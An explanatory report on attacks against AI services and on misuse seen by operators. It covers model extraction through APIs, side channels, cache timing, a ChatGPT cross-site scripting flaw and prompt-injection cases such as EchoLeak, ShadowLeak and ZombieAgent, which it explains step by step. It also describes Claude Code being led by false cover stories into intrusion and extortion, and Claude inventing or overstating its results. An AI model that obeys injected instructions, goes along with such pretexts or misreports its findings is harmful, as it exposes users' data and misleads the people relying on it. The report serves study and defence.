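| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

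The customer sees only the four columns of scores, but the third row is twice the first plus the second, and every further prompt would also give some mixture of the first two rows. Only two rows are independent, so the hidden vector has two entries. For a real model, an attacker collects more score lists than the suspected width and calculates how many are independent, a number called the rank. Rounding makes the calculation slightly inexact, but the attacker can stop counting where the size of the independent components clearly drops.

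The same data reveal the last layer up to a change of coordinates. For example, doubling every entry of W and halving every entry of h leaves the scores unchanged, so no customer could tell the two versions apart. The data do not reveal the earlier layers, which contain most of the model.

Commercial interfaces did not return complete score lists, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers combined these two features to bring each token into the visible list and work out its original score. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, which had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

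OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. OpenAI stopped score adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reports, which also prevented customers from using the two features together for legitimate purposes. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of AI services, notes that the interface determines how much an adversary can observe. It also notes that earlier research on machine-learning services had shown that such interfaces leak models, so OpenAI and Google had some warning. The attack did little direct harm to users, because a layer's width contains no user data.

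### What encrypted messages reveal

Encryption hides a message's content from anyone who intercepts it, but not its approximate size or when it was sent. Size and timing are side channels, meaning aspects of a system's behavior that can leak information. Chat assistants are especially exposed because they send a reply while generating it, often one token at a time.

Suppose an assistant sends "You", " have" and " diabetes" one at a time. Someone watching the network cannot read the words, but can subtract the fixed overhead of each message and see that the pieces are 3, 5 and 9 characters long. Many phrases fit those three lengths, but far fewer plausible replies fit a sequence of a hundred. Assistants also tend to reuse the same phrasing, which makes their replies easier to guess.

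In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained language models to guess a reply from the lengths of its tokens. They reported that they could reconstruct 29% of replies accurately and infer the topic of 55%. The observer doesn't need an account with the service and only has to see the traffic, which an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to do.

Services can send tokens in groups or disguise their length with meaningless characters, called padding. But Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that packet size and timing could reveal a conversation's topic even when tokens were grouped. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish conversations about one sensitive subject, such as money laundering, from unrelated traffic, and tested them on 28 models.

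Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to whether such surveillance would work, because conversations on the chosen subject are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns it, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. The Microsoft researchers therefore tested at this kind of ratio. For many of the models, they could set the classifier so strictly that it raised no false alarms and still caught 5% to 20% of the target conversations. A government looking for people to investigate might be satisfied with catching one in twenty. The researchers trained the classifiers on traffic they had generated themselves, and real conversations would probably be harder to classify because they change subject and their phrasing varies.

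OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures after learning of the attack. OpenAI, for example, adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply. This padding uses more bandwidth. If each piece is one token, averaging four characters, and the operator pads it to 32, a reply of 1,000 tokens grows from 4,000 characters to 32,000. That is less data than a small photograph, but it adds up over billions of replies. Padding also leaves the timing of the pieces visible. Sending the whole reply at once would hide most of it, but the user would have to wait longer to start reading.

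### What shared caches reveal

Timing can also leak information between customers who share a server. A model has to process the whole prompt before it starts to reply. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so the server may keep the intermediate results in a prompt cache. A later prompt with the same opening can reuse them, so its reply starts sooner.

If customers share one cache, one customer can test a guess about what another has sent by sending the same text and timing the response. A fast response suggests that the guess was right. Gu and colleagues tested commercial services for shared caches in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent some prompts that would find a match in a shared cache and others that would not, then tested statistically whether the response times differed. They found caches shared between users at seven providers, including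 OpenAI, and some providers separated their caches after the researchers notified them.

The attack is limited because the attacker has to guess the text from its beginning, and a failed guess may put the guessed text in the cache, which spoils a second measurement. Guessing is feasible when most of the prompt is a known template. If only a first name is missing and there are 1,000 candidates, the attacker needs at most 1,000 guesses. If a date of birth within the past century is also missing, the maximum rises to about 36.5 million, and cached results usually expire before anyone could try them all.

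Giving each customer a separate cache blocks this route but repeats work. If 1,000 customers use the same 2,000-token opening, the model processes those tokens once with a shared cache, but two million tokens in total with separate caches. A customer who sends the same opening all day still saves nearly as much computation as before, so separate caches add the most work when many customers use the same public template.

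There is less evidence about how well such defences work than about the attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated defences on live services at less than half the rate at which they had evaluated attacks.

### A shared link that opened private chats

In October 2026 the security firm Parameter reported a flaw in ChatGPT's web application to OpenAI. As menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* stresses, the danger was in receiving a link, and the victim need not have shared anything, whereas the conversations that search engines listed in 2025 were ones people had chosen to share.

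ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation. Because the page may contain hostile code, the preview runs in a separate frame with its own web address, and the browser blocks it from accessing the main page. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains how researchers at Parameter got around this barrier. They created a shared conversation containing a preview and an interactive mathematical graph. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a software library with an on-screen keyboard for formulas, into the main page. The keyboard accepted messages from any sender, including the preview, and inserted the code they contained into the main page without proper checks.

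That code ran with the access of whoever had opened the link. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), the code could list the victim's conversations, open private ones, send excerpts to an outside server and take actions in the victim's account. In the first version, the victim had to click on the preview. The researchers later made the preview start by itself, so opening the link was enough.

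Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity from P2 to P1 on 21 October and blocked the attack in the web application on 26 October. It paid a $5,000 reward, which the developer Simon Willison thought low for a flaw with such reach, as Estado de Minas' *Um simples link compartilhado escondia um risco no ChatGPT* also reports. Parameter published its findings on 28 October, but the MathLive library still accepted outside messages by default until MathLive changed its keyboard's setting on 31 October. ChatGPT's users were already safe from this attack, but other websites that used the library may not have been.

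Developers have known about this type of flaw, cross-site scripting, for decades, and it had affected ChatGPT's shared conversations before. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* describes a flaw that let attackers hide code in images until 30 March 2025, and Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes another route involving uploaded files. The combination of preview and keyboard may have been new, but developers already knew the danger of putting a stranger's content on a page where a user is logged in. A test of the preview alone could have found its barrier intact. To find the flaw, a tester would have had to open the preview and the graph on the same page and try to send a message from one to the other.

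Parameter proved that the leak was possible, and OpenAI reproduced it, so that part of the evidence is strong. Parameter tested only accounts it controlled, as responsible researchers must, and said it had found no evidence of attacks on real users. This is weak reassurance, because Parameter could not see other people's accounts. Even OpenAI might have struggled to distinguish a successful attack from the victim reading old chats, because the requests would have come from the victim's own browser and session.

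## Outside tests and field sightings: instructions hidden in mail, files and web pages

Parameter's attack ran code in the victim's browser, but attackers often don't need code. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions in ordinary English and places them in material that a model reads, such as mail or a web page, and the model may follow them. Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, a prompt injection usually has the user as its victim, and the user may never see the text.

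### Why a model obeys text it should only read

Programmers solved an older version of this problem in databases. A program that looks up a customer can send the database its command and the customer's name separately. The database will then never run the name as a command, even if someone typed a command into the name box. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a stranger's e-mail in the same text as the user's request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, concluded from their experiments that data and instructions "are not disentangled" in such a model.

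Developers can put markers around an e-mail and train the model to ignore commands between them. But the model reads the markers as tokens, like the rest of the text, and the training only makes it less likely to obey those commands. Checking the text beforehand also has limits. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that a program can reject a malformed database entry, but free text has no fixed form to check against.

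A strict rule against acting on anything in a document would block these attacks, but it would also prevent much of what people want from an assistant, such as following an installation guide or doing what a colleague asks in her latest message. A stranger trying to steal data can write "Please send the figures to the address below" in the same words a colleague would use. The model therefore has to infer who wrote the request and what the user wanted, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until the model gets it wrong.

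### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data this way when a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written and has some way to send data out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

Suppose Clara asks her mail assistant to summarise the day's messages. Her dentist has confirmed an appointment on Tuesday, and a stranger has sent an advertisement for garden furniture. The advertisement also contains a request, in white text on a white background, to include a picture from the stranger's website in any summary and add the day of Clara's next appointment to the picture's web address. The application passes both messages to the model. If the model follows the request, the summary ends with a picture whose address contains the word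 "Tuesday". Clara's device loads the picture automatically, and the stranger's web server records that address. Clara sees an ordinary summary, perhaps with a broken image at the bottom.

If the assistant could not open the dentist's message, it could not reveal what the message says. If it read only messages from people Clara knows, it would probably never see the stranger's request. If the application loaded no outside pictures or pages, Clara might get an odd summary, but the stranger would learn nothing. Removing any of these abilities makes the assistant less useful, so products tend to keep all three. It is also easy to overlook that opening a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an assistant that can only "read" the web can still send data in the address.

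The three conditions apply to theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do harm without sending any private data out.

Many people already give agents the access an attacker would need. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their e-mail, 33% to their web browser and 29% to their cloud storage.

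### The warning from early chat search

Greshake and colleagues published their experiments in February 2023, when Microsoft had just launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in part of a page's source that browsers do not display, and kept the page on their own computer so that nobody else would find it.

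In one test, the hidden text asked Bing Chat to find out the user's name without raising suspicion. A researcher, posing as a user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans and his work. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name, and it later offered him a link with a code supposedly based on that name. The attackers had supplied only the goal, so Bing Chat generated the steps of the conversation itself. Bing Chat also ended a session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page.

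The researchers had also built a mock assistant with e-mail, an address book and a memory, before any comparable product existed. One injected message made the assistant forward it to the user's contacts, so it could spread like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, and then it followed the injected text again. These were single demonstrations on prepared data, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. A similar attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less effective inside larger programs.

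### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and their company's files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider without the victim clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct how the attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, got past three defences.

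Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions in incoming text. The attacker's e-mail was worded as a business request to the employee who received it, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents and followed the instructions in it. Its answer contained a link to the attacker's server with confidential data in the address. A filter meant to remove the link missed it because it recognised only one of the two common ways of writing links. The attacker could make the employee's browser load the link automatically by writing it as a picture. The browser accepted pictures only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages on request, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

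If the three defences each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, one attack in a thousand would get past all of them. That figure does not apply to an attacker who adapts and beats the defences one at a time.

Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. No loss was shown, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said no attacker had obtained sensitive user data. Outsiders cannot check this because Microsoft holds the logs.

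Microsoft also offers customers settings that remove one of the conditions for theft, such as one that stops Copilot from processing external e-mail. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* warns that these settings can make Copilot less useful.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", and say people had considered such attacks largely theoretical. Willison, writing on the day of the announcement, described it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. That makes the broad claim hard to accept, though EchoLeak may well have been the first such attack on this kind of product that didn't require a click.

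### A repair that new features undid

In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an e-mail, sent to a test mailbox, that caused Deep Research to find an employee's name and address in another message and send them to an outside server. Deep Research sent the data by opening a web page from OpenAI's servers, whereas EchoLeak relied on a picture loading on the victim's own screen, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the data leave.

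Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused a plain request to send the data out and several disguised versions of it. When it met a suspicious address, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it. But ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see where each attempt had stopped and rewrite the e-mail accordingly. The final version worked every time in repeated tests. Radware does not say how many tests it ran. If it ran only five, the results would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that fails up to 45% of the time. Even so, the sequence shows that a patient attacker could get past safeguards that would stop a careless one.

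Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware published the finding on 18 September in its advisory of the same name (2025). It demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but argued that shared documents, calendar invitations and other connected sources could carry the same instructions.

Eight days later, Radware's *ZombieAgent* reported a way around the fix. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer attach stolen data to them. The new e-mail supplied a set of ready-made addresses, each standing for a letter, digit or space. ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order, which the new rule allowed because no address was altered.

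The rule was too weak because any choice among n addresses can carry log₂ n bits of information. With one address for each of 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, each request carries log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. With only two addresses, each request would still carry one bit, so the same data would leak, only more slowly. Stopping the leak requires refusing to open a stranger's addresses.

ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. OpenAI had anticipated some of the danger, so ChatGPT could not use memory after using a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail) in the same conversation, and it could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. If a user shared a malicious file, the file could add an instruction to memory to look up a particular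 e-mail before every reply and do what the e-mail said. The attacker's web addresses were in the e-mail rather than in memory, so the attack worked without breaking either restriction.

With the note in place, the attack could leak something from every later conversation. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice without any data leaving the account. They also collected e-mail addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same message to each address.

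Tenable, another security company, had first contacted OpenAI about the danger to ChatGPT's memory in December 2024, nine months before Radware's report. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how comments on popular websites could plant instructions in that memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware's report.

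### Did anyone use ZombieAgent to steal data?

The OECD's AI incident monitor collects reports of incidents and publishes machine-written summaries. Its entry for this flaw, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, claims that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before the fix. Radware's own report does not support this. It describes the researchers' demonstrations and names no victim, attacker or stolen data apart from the examples in its tests.

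Radware's January 2026 press release comes closer, quoting a company vice president on a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". But the release's legal notice gives that sentence as an example of a forward-looking statement, a category it uses for plans, opinions and forecasts rather than historical fact. The quote is therefore poor evidence that a theft took place.

The OECD's monitor may have counted a successful demonstration as a theft. Its entry for Radware's earlier finding, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, classes the flaw as an incident but notes that nobody had confirmed any exploitation. A theft could still have happened. The data would have left through OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI could search for traces of earlier attacks.

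### More products in 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI systems within about ten days. The attacks had less in common than Constantin (2026) suggests in *AI agent security*, which argues that all four exposed the same flaw.

Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, that start with a click. Another extension could forge that click. Browsers mark clicks that come from software, but TechRadar reports that Claude for Chrome did not check for the mark. The attack works only if the user has installed a rogue extension and, by default, approves the task. On a standard 10-point severity scale, the flaw scored 7.7 with approval switched on and 9.6 with it off. This is an ordinary software error, much like the MathLive keyboard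 that accepted messages from any sender, so better training of the model would not fix it.

Its repair history looks more like ZombieAgent's. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* says that in May 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX bypassed an Anthropic patch for a related flaw within three hours. Anthropic then limited other extensions to the fixed set of tasks, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the remaining gap was still open eight versions later.

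The second team's attack did use hidden text. According to CybersecAsia, a single e-mail could make a personal agent store a false fact, conceal the change from its user and rely on the fact later. Two months earlier, *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) had shown that planted text can lie dormant in memory until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as money. Weeks may separate the e-mail from the leak, which makes the attack hard to notice. But *Bad Memory* (2026) found that both the attacks' success and how long the planted text survived varied substantially between systems and models, so results from one assistant may not apply to another.

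Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises the other two results. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues found that fewer than ten malicious examples could make a model write insecure code, even for new tasks. The security company PromptArmor found that connectors often gain new functions without the user's control, so one that was safe when the user approved it may later provide a way to send data out. The article reports no victims of any of the four attacks.

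Other researchers studied AI browsers, in which an agent can act on any site where the user is logged in. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading data on another, but an agent that can use both can carry instructions and data between them. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that four of the seven AI browsers tested were vulnerable to attacks that tricked the agent into handing over personal data.

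In August the security company Zenity presented more than 20 problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, hidden text on a newsletter's sign-up page made the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser message everyone in the user's WhatsApp contacts, inviting them to sign up too. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes a calendar invitation that took over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet browser, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed. These were demonstrations, and no real users suffered losses. Gulf News says the researchers found Atlas the best protected, but SC Media says only Chrome with Google's Gemini did well. SC Media also reports that only Google fixed everything Zenity reported to it. The other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing.

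Manus, an agent that can connect to Gmail, shows that a safeguard can act too late. TechRadar reported in October 2026 that Manus recognised a malicious instruction in an e-mail from the security firm Salt Labs and warned the user. The researchers then hid harmless code in an unusual notation. Manus ran the code on its own server while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty and says that it no longer works. The test showed that an outsider could run code on the server, but it showed no loss of data.

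### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, using their own accounts or prepared data. There are far fewer sightings, meaning attacks that someone built to use on strangers.

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two sets of websites with hidden instructions for agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that one posed as the documentation of a programming library. It told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key and paying a cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank it as the genuine site. The attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find both sets.

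Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, and four of them (15%) made the payment. The share among agents in use could differ, because people do not use the 26 models equally and may require approval for purchases. Two models classified the imitation site as genuine, but none did when also given the real site for comparison. The malicious sites were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and nobody has shown that a customer's agent paid. Cryptocurrency payments often leave a public record, but counting them would not show whether agents made them, because the first site also tried to cheat human programmers.

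In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. This is evidence of their intent, but it does not show that anyone has lost money or data.

The most direct sighting came in October. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm Forever Security found an instruction file for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malicious software and send out session tokens, which let a thief use an account without the password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The firm could not determine how the file had arrived, but assumed that a compromised website had placed it there through the browser.

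The firm reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both agents are designed to look for files with this name and follow them, so neither was malfunctioning. The weakness came from running them in a folder where websites can save files without asking. Forever Security advises users not to start an agent in that folder and to keep approval steps on.

Sightings are rare partly because few people are in a position to make them. Zenity's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* says that most research on AI security still takes place in laboratories. To observe real attackers, the company set up decoy AI services on the internet. Attackers soon arrived, but the paper mostly describes them scanning for exposed servers, stealing computing power and exploiting known software flaws. A decoy server can record such break-ins, but it would not record an e-mail sent to an office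 worker whose assistant reads the inbox.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. Radware's ShadowLeak report ends with an invitation to join a trial of its product, and SOC Prime notes that Aim Labs has built safeguards against the type of flaw it found in Copilot. The evidence for the flaws themselves is strong, because Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed and fixed them. Claims about how often attackers use such flaws deserve more caution, because security companies benefit from alarming findings and are often the only ones to have seen the evidence. For example, no operator has confirmed Forever Security's file the way Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak in its advisory.

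### A published warning

Greshake and colleagues described most of these attacks long before researchers found them in the products. The right-hand column shows when researchers first contacted the operator or reported the flaw to it.

| Attack | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Later findings in products |
|---|---|---|
| A mail assistant gives away private data | Described as possible | Microsoft 365 Copilot, January 2025; ChatGPT's Deep Research, June 2025 |
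| Injected text survives in memory | Demonstrated on a mock assistant | ChatGPT, December 2024 and September 2025 |
| An attack spreads through the victim's contacts | Demonstrated on a mock mail application | ChatGPT with Gmail, September 2025; Atlas with WhatsApp, January 2026 |

By these dates, prompt injection was a known problem, and operators had acted on the warning. Microsoft had given Copilot three defences, and OpenAI had trained its agent to refuse suspicious requests and had restricted how memory and connectors could work together. But the companies connected their assistants to mailboxes and files even though nobody had a complete fix.

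Developers did learn details that the 2023 paper could not have given them, such as that an approved Teams service would fetch an attacker's page. But researchers looking for flaws found these details, and they could have done the same work before release. Radware credits three people with ShadowLeak, which they reported about four months after Deep Research's launch. A developer could give a team of that size four months to test an unreleased product. It would have to repeat the testing whenever it added a feature, because attacks can combine features, as ZombieAgent did with memory and connectors.

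## What operators' records of misuse show

Even a team with months to attack a product before release cannot observe what thousands of strangers will choose to do with it. After release, the operator can see some of this in its logs. OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024, and Anthropic since 2025, describing what users did before the company banned them for misuse.

### What OpenAI expected in 2020 and found by 2022

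OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, especially influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It therefore aimed its first rules and detection systems at misleading political text from GPT-3 and, later, malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model at the time. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies.

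Neither use needs an advanced model, and spammers had been advertising pills for decades. The company's researchers had focused on the misuse that worried them most, which did not predict well what people would try.

OpenAI also based one of its safeguards on a wrong guess. It limited the length of GPT-3's replies because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer replies then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. This is not very surprising, since someone who wants a 1,000-word article can ask for five 200-word passages, and a spam advertisement fits under almost any limit. OpenAI came to believe that short comments that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk.

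Academic benchmarks did not match the misuse that OpenAI saw. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of offensive text together as "toxicity". They also left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. The company built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter training data. It admitted that it had been slower to act on misuse for which it had no clear policy.

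### The influence operations that did come

In 2024 Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters that AI helped influence operations write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). In an August 2026 case that fits this, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 34 of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the community's website were copies of other people's work, and OpenAI's models had not written the site's content.

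Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had found ways to reach an audience. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian group that ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating it has given so far, and the Iranian one 4.

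The Iranian group also generated batches of political comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI found little engagement with them. The long articles seem to have done better than the short comments, contrary to what OpenAI had come to expect in 2022. One operation is not enough evidence to tell which format is generally more dangerous.

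The Russian group used OpenAI's models mainly to write internal reports, as Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* notes. The reports gave investigators an unusual but unreliable view of the operation. In them, the group claimed, for example, to have tried to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia. OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims, and it found that the group had asked the models to suggest incidents it could take credit for. The logs recorded what the group told the models, including what it wanted an employer to believe.

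### An extortion campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. OpenAI's early concern about malicious software was that a model would write code for a person to use, but in this case the model also carried out much of the attack.

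The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code consulted in every session. The file included a cover story that the user tested the security of companies' networks under official support contracts. Claude Code looked for weak points, collected passwords, helped to break in and sorted the stolen data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. It gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

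The cover story worked because it describes a real job. Security testers break into networks with the owners' permission, and their requests to a coding agent could be identical to a criminal's. The model cannot check with the supposed client. Outsiders can't easily judge how plausible this particular story looked, because the report prints simulated instructions and ransom notes instead of the originals.

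Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity and another detection method for its routine enforcement. It also gave partners technical indicators (traces, such as network addresses, that help others recognise the same attacker).

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, within weeks of that report, Anthropic detected a more automated operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

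The attackers built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude Code. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked acceptable on its own, and Claude did not see the larger plan. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

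Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the figure depends heavily on what one counts. In the example above, the person's share of the working time could be anything from under 1% to about 14%. The attackers' system sent thousands of requests at its peak, so people would account for a tiny share of the requests, though they made all the decisions about whom to attack. Anthropic inferred its estimate from the speed, volume and pattern of activity and does not publish a formula. The estimate is reasonable evidence of extensive automation, but it is not a measurement that can be compared across campaigns.

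Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. The attackers had to check its claims, and investigators reading the same logs could not assume that a reported break-in had happened.

#### Can anyone check it?

The public report on GTG-1002 names no victims and lists no network addresses, so other companies could not use it to search their own systems for the attackers. Anthropic said that it had informed the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. This may have helped them, but the public still has to trust Anthropic's account. The National (2026) reported that when Anthropic published its next threat report, a user on X complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

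That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), partly answers the objection because it lists domains and network addresses for several cases. It also describes a Russian espionage campaign that used hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. Such evidence can confirm that an attacker existed and how the attack reached its victims, but not how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic and the attacker have the conversations.

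In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic also responds to the objection that a company should perhaps stop releasing models that can do this. It argues that the same abilities help defenders, and says its own investigators used Claude to analyse data from the case. The argument may be right, but Anthropic does not measure how much defenders gain, so we cannot tell from this case whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

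#### What was new

Anthropic's evaluations had already shown models' cyber abilities doubling in six months. When it announced the case, it said it had predicted further progress but was struck by how quickly it had happened at scale. Under the distinction drawn at the start, this was a problem Anthropic had foreseen but misjudged. The cover story fits better among the known but unrepaired problems, since the extortionist had used much the same one and Anthropic had already published it.

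After this case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that how attackers organise a model's work now identifies the dangerous ones better than their technical skill does. It updated its classifiers again as a result. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware and other attack tools. OpenAI had already prepared for this at the time of Codex.

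### Copying a model by asking it millions of questions

Some misuse consists of requests that would be harmless from anyone else. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Its September report added to the list:

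| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
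| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The two sets of counts do not show how fast copying grew. The February figures have no dates, and Anthropic improved its detection between the two sets, so the later counts may cover a larger share of the traffic.

The September report also describes a privacy problem. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and displayed Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One engineer's requests contained internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that this material would reach an American firm. Anthropic learned this by examining the traffic, so investigating misuse can itself expose other people's secrets to the operator.

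#### How far the accusations hold up

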